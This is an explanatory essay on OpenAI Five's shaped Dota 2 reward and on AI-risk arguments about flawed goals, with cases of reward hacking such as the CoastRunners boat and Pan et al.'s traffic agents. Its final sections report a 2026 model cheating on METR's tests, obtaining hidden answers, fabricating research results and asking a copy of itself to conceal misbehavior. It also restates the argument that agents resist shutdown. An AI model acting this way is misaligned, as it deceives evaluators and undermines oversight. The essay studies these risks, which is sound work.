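It is hard to tell which behaviors came from the shaped reward, because most of what it encouraged also wins games. The rewards for towers may have taught the heroes to group up and attack them, but professionals, who care only about the result, do the same. In June 2018, OpenAI also observed that the system repeatedly gave up the lane that was safest for its own heroes to control the enemy's safest lane. None of the listed rewards was specifically for that trade. By then it was the prevailing tactic among professionals, and Blitz said he had learned it only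 after eight years of play.

The early preference for large fights also weakened while the list of rewards stayed nearly the same. More training, a longer horizon, more reward sharing and the removal of the extra couriers could all have contributed.

OpenAI reports training only one five-hero agent without the shaped reward, which it rewarded only for winning. That agent played the opening worse, but this can't be attributed to the reward alone because the agent was also weaker overall and had a horizon twenty times as long. To isolate the reward's effect, OpenAI would have needed to compare how often two agents of equal skill, with the same horizon but different rewards, fought, farmed or attacked towers. No published source reports such a comparison.

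## What the case says about strong optimizers and imperfect goals

Jaime Sevilla, who commented on the level-25 bug under the name Jsevillamol, had a broader question about AI risk in mind. In some classic accounts, a small error in a powerful AI system's goal is enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI Five trained on a goal with known errors, became good enough to beat the world champions, and still did what its makers wanted.

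### How a small error could become a disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a stark version of the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009), claiming that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagined minds that each lacked one piece of human value. One that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. One that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might settle for the feeling. Yudkowsky thought several different omissions would each be fatal, though not that every omission would be.

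The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of the variables the objective leaves out.

Suppose a delivery company asks a program for the fastest schedule but doesn't tell it to include the drivers' rest breaks. A weak program that makes small changes to last year's schedule will leave most of the breaks in place. A strong one will search far more schedules, and the fastest of them has no breaks. The objective has the same flaw in both cases, but the flaw causes much damage only when the program is strong.

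The last step of the argument is that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. This applies even to a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If so, future AI systems that pursue their goals very effectively will probably gather resources and resist being switched off.

### From possible goals to likely ones

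Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to the "probably". In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), he points out that most possible airplane designs leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of about 10^30 arrangements has them all closed, and engineers choose that one every time. Counting possible designs is therefore a poor way to predict what people will build, and how they build it matters more.

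Garfinkel expects the way people build AI to favor harmless goals, because an agent acquires its goals and its skills in the same training. He gives the example of a house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust. It would start ripping open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. Its developers would notice this long before the robot became superhumanly good at it, and they would have no usable product until they fixed it.

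*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that when an agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. By this standard OpenAI's shaped reward was almost certainly hackable, so some policy would have collected more of it while winning less. But it doesn't follow that training would ever arrive at such a policy. And if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there are always some pairs of different, non-constant rewards that it can't hack.

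In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that value is fragile in the relevant sense. She notes that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human value, whereas a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators rarely leave out the nose. Grace thinks how close an AI's goals must be to ours is a quantitative question, and nobody knows the answer.

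Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Both critics also accept that disaster is possible. Grace accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, and its real goal could be almost anything. Garfinkel worries about an "unhappy valley", in which training works well enough for a system to look right but leaves errors too subtle for people to see. His example is an AI that plans cities, since a bad city plan is much harder to recognize than a torn couch.

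### The case for optimism

OpenAI's success with a seriously buggy reward counts against the view that optimization amplifies small errors. Sevilla himself called it hardly conclusive, and one bug that rarely took effect would be weak evidence on its own. But OpenAI's reward differed from winning throughout the project, and agents that trained more on it won more. Rerun, trained on the same reward, overtook OpenAI Five. If strong optimization had made the reward diverge from winning, more training should at some point have made the agents worse at winning. Berner and colleagues report a plateau late in the main run and temporary drops after some changes, but no lasting decline.

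The project also fits Garfinkel's account of how developers catch mistakes. The agents' habit of grouping all five heroes in one lane is comparable to the torn couch in that account. It appeared while the agents were still weak, and the team responded before going further.

However, the errors in OpenAI's reward were fairly mild. Yudkowsky and Russell were concerned with goals that leave out something people value. In Dota 2, OpenAI ultimately valued only winning, which was on the list of rewards. Everything else on the list was a means to winning. The list did leave out wards, and the final agent placed them poorly, but nobody cares about wards for their own sake. If neglecting them made the agent lose games, that would have lowered its reward too.

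So OpenAI Five is not much of a counterexample to Russell's claim, which applies only when people care about one of the missing variables. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a strong optimizer can receive a lot of extra reward for useful intermediate steps and still pursue a final goal that is also in the reward. That is still useful to know, because the extra rewards could have outweighed the final goal, and some of the incentives described earlier favored that outcome.

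The case doesn't much support Grace's argument either, because she is hopeful about goals that a system learns from a large amount of data. OpenAI's experts wrote their list by hand, which she compares to a child drawing a face from memory, when they are likely to forget the nose.

### The work behind the success

A more pessimistic reader can reply that people had to keep OpenAI Five aimed at winning. They watched its games, penalized heroes that strayed from their lanes, subtracted the enemy's reward, and let scripts make some decisions. When Rerun had trouble with the Divine Rapier, they removed the item.

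The team also chose which versions of the agent to keep. Berner and colleagues count only 180 days of training in the main run, which took ten months because the team restarted it and returned to earlier versions. They mention many failed surgeries besides the twenty-odd that succeeded. When the team handed control of buyback to the agent, for example, it chose which version to keep using a rating that depended on wins. The team was in effect a second optimizer. The training algorithm maximized the shaped reward, and the team could correct for some of the algorithm's errors by keeping the versions that won.

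Rerun needed much less of this attention, which supports the optimistic reading. But it started from an environment and settings developed during the first run, and Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of that run.

The lane ablation suggests that some of the corrections were unnecessary, so the agent probably needed less correction than OpenAI gave it. But because OpenAI did all this work, describing the case as a flawed reward plus a great deal of computing power would be inaccurate.

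Selection also affects which projects become well known. An agent that had learned to collect gold forever would not have played OG on stage, and its makers might never have written a long report about it. Published failures are a selected sample too, since people like to share the funny ones. We therefore can't learn how often flawed rewards cause trouble by counting famous successes or failures.

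### The boat that didn't finish the race

One of those famous failures, the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners, came from OpenAI. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

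OpenAI Five could have ended up collecting creeps in the same way, but at least three things were different.

OpenAI Five was rewarded for destroying the Ancient, but the boat got no separate reward for finishing its race. The boat could also circle undisturbed, whereas a Dota team that only collects gold leaves its opponents free to destroy its base. In self-play, those opponents are as skilled as the team.

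The third and perhaps most important difference was how the developers measured success. The boat's training reward was also its benchmark score, so its results looked outstanding, and someone had to watch it to find out that it wasn't racing well. A Dota agent that farmed instead of winning would have dropped in OpenAI's ratings even if nobody had watched it play.

### Which of Dota 2's advantages exist elsewhere

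Two more features of Dota 2 limited the harm from mistakes. In June 2018 the system played 180 years of games against itself every day, according to OpenAI, and nobody suffered when it lost. The policy could also act only inside the game, by picking from a list of moves. The code that computed its reward and rating ran elsewhere, out of its reach.

The table compares these features with those of the boat race and Garfinkel's city planner. The city planner is hypothetical, so its entries are judgments.

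| Feature | OpenAI Five | Boat race | AI city planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can check the real goal exactly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reward includes the real goal | Yes | No | Only in part |
| An opponent gains if the agent neglects the goal | Yes | No | No |
| Developers measure success separately from reward | Yes | No | Possible, but slow |
| Failures in training are harmless | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation |
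| The agent can act only inside a game | Yes | Yes | No, once people build its plans |

The boat agent had the last two advantages and still failed, so they limit the damage from a bad reward but don't prevent it. A computer can easily check whether a boat has finished a race, so OpenAI could also have measured success separately from the reward, but it hadn't expected to need to.

Having an opponent is the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. A city planner, for example, has no rival who immediately profits from every badly placed road. In self-play, OpenAI Five constantly faced opponents that could exploit its mistakes, although copies of the same agent shared its blind spots, as the human exploits showed.

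Berner and colleagues were fairly careful in generalizing from their results. They hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams if developers could simulate it in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, but most of the work people want from AI does not meet those conditions.

### Whether stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more

Sevilla suggested distorting a reward on purpose to see when behavior breaks down. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran similar experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

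In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five it fell suddenly, when the agents switched to a different kind of behavior.

| Error in the reward | Cases | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of what people want | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

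In one traffic task, the true aim was short commutes, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramp never got anywhere, so the average commute became much longer.

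Checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards would not have given much warning, because it was strong in most of the tasks. OpenAI chose the statistics in its reward because they correlate with winning in ordinary play, but this alone doesn't show that the correlation would hold under strong optimization.

OpenAI's reward looks most like the first row of the table, since it counted winning along with many other things. Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights did harm as networks grew, which may help explain why OpenAI succeeded despite its rough choices. That result is not entirely reassuring, because when Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a reward with wrong weights, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

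We also can't estimate from nine deliberately flawed cases how often the rewards that engineers write in earnest will fail. One flawed reward turned out well. It rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and more capable agents survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game. But some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so keeping an agent inside a simulation doesn't prevent it from exploiting the simulator.

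The sudden drops are a problem for Garfinkel's expectation that developers will anticipate problems. He based it partly on the observation that small changes to a network's parameters rarely change its behavior drastically. Pan and colleagues compared separately trained networks of very different sizes, so their results don't directly contradict that observation. But a developer who moves to a much larger model makes the kind of jump they studied. OpenAI quadrupled the size of its network's memory layer after June 2018 and reported no such drop, though its range of sizes was much smaller than the range Pan and colleagues studied.

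### Cheating by language models in 2026

Evidence now also comes from language models, which are far more general than a Dota agent. In June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the next month as its flagship. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

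METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answers. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

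| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same set of attempts. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR doubts that the model is far ahead of its competitors.

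OpenAI never had this difficulty with Dota 2, because the game's rules define destroying the enemy's Ancient as a win. A software test only approximates whether an agent did the task as asked, and an agent that can read files and run code may be able to access the test itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the environment in which METR was evaluating it. OpenAI Five received a description of the game but no information about how OpenAI would score it.

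Cheating in a test doesn't prove that the training reward was at fault. METR examined a finished model, not the rewards used to train it, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The behavior also occurred outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

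METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with monitoring the model's use inside the company and with not training against its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

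A future model that showed much less of this behavior could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This would be a version of Garfinkel's unhappy valley. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR says outside evaluators can't settle the matter with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
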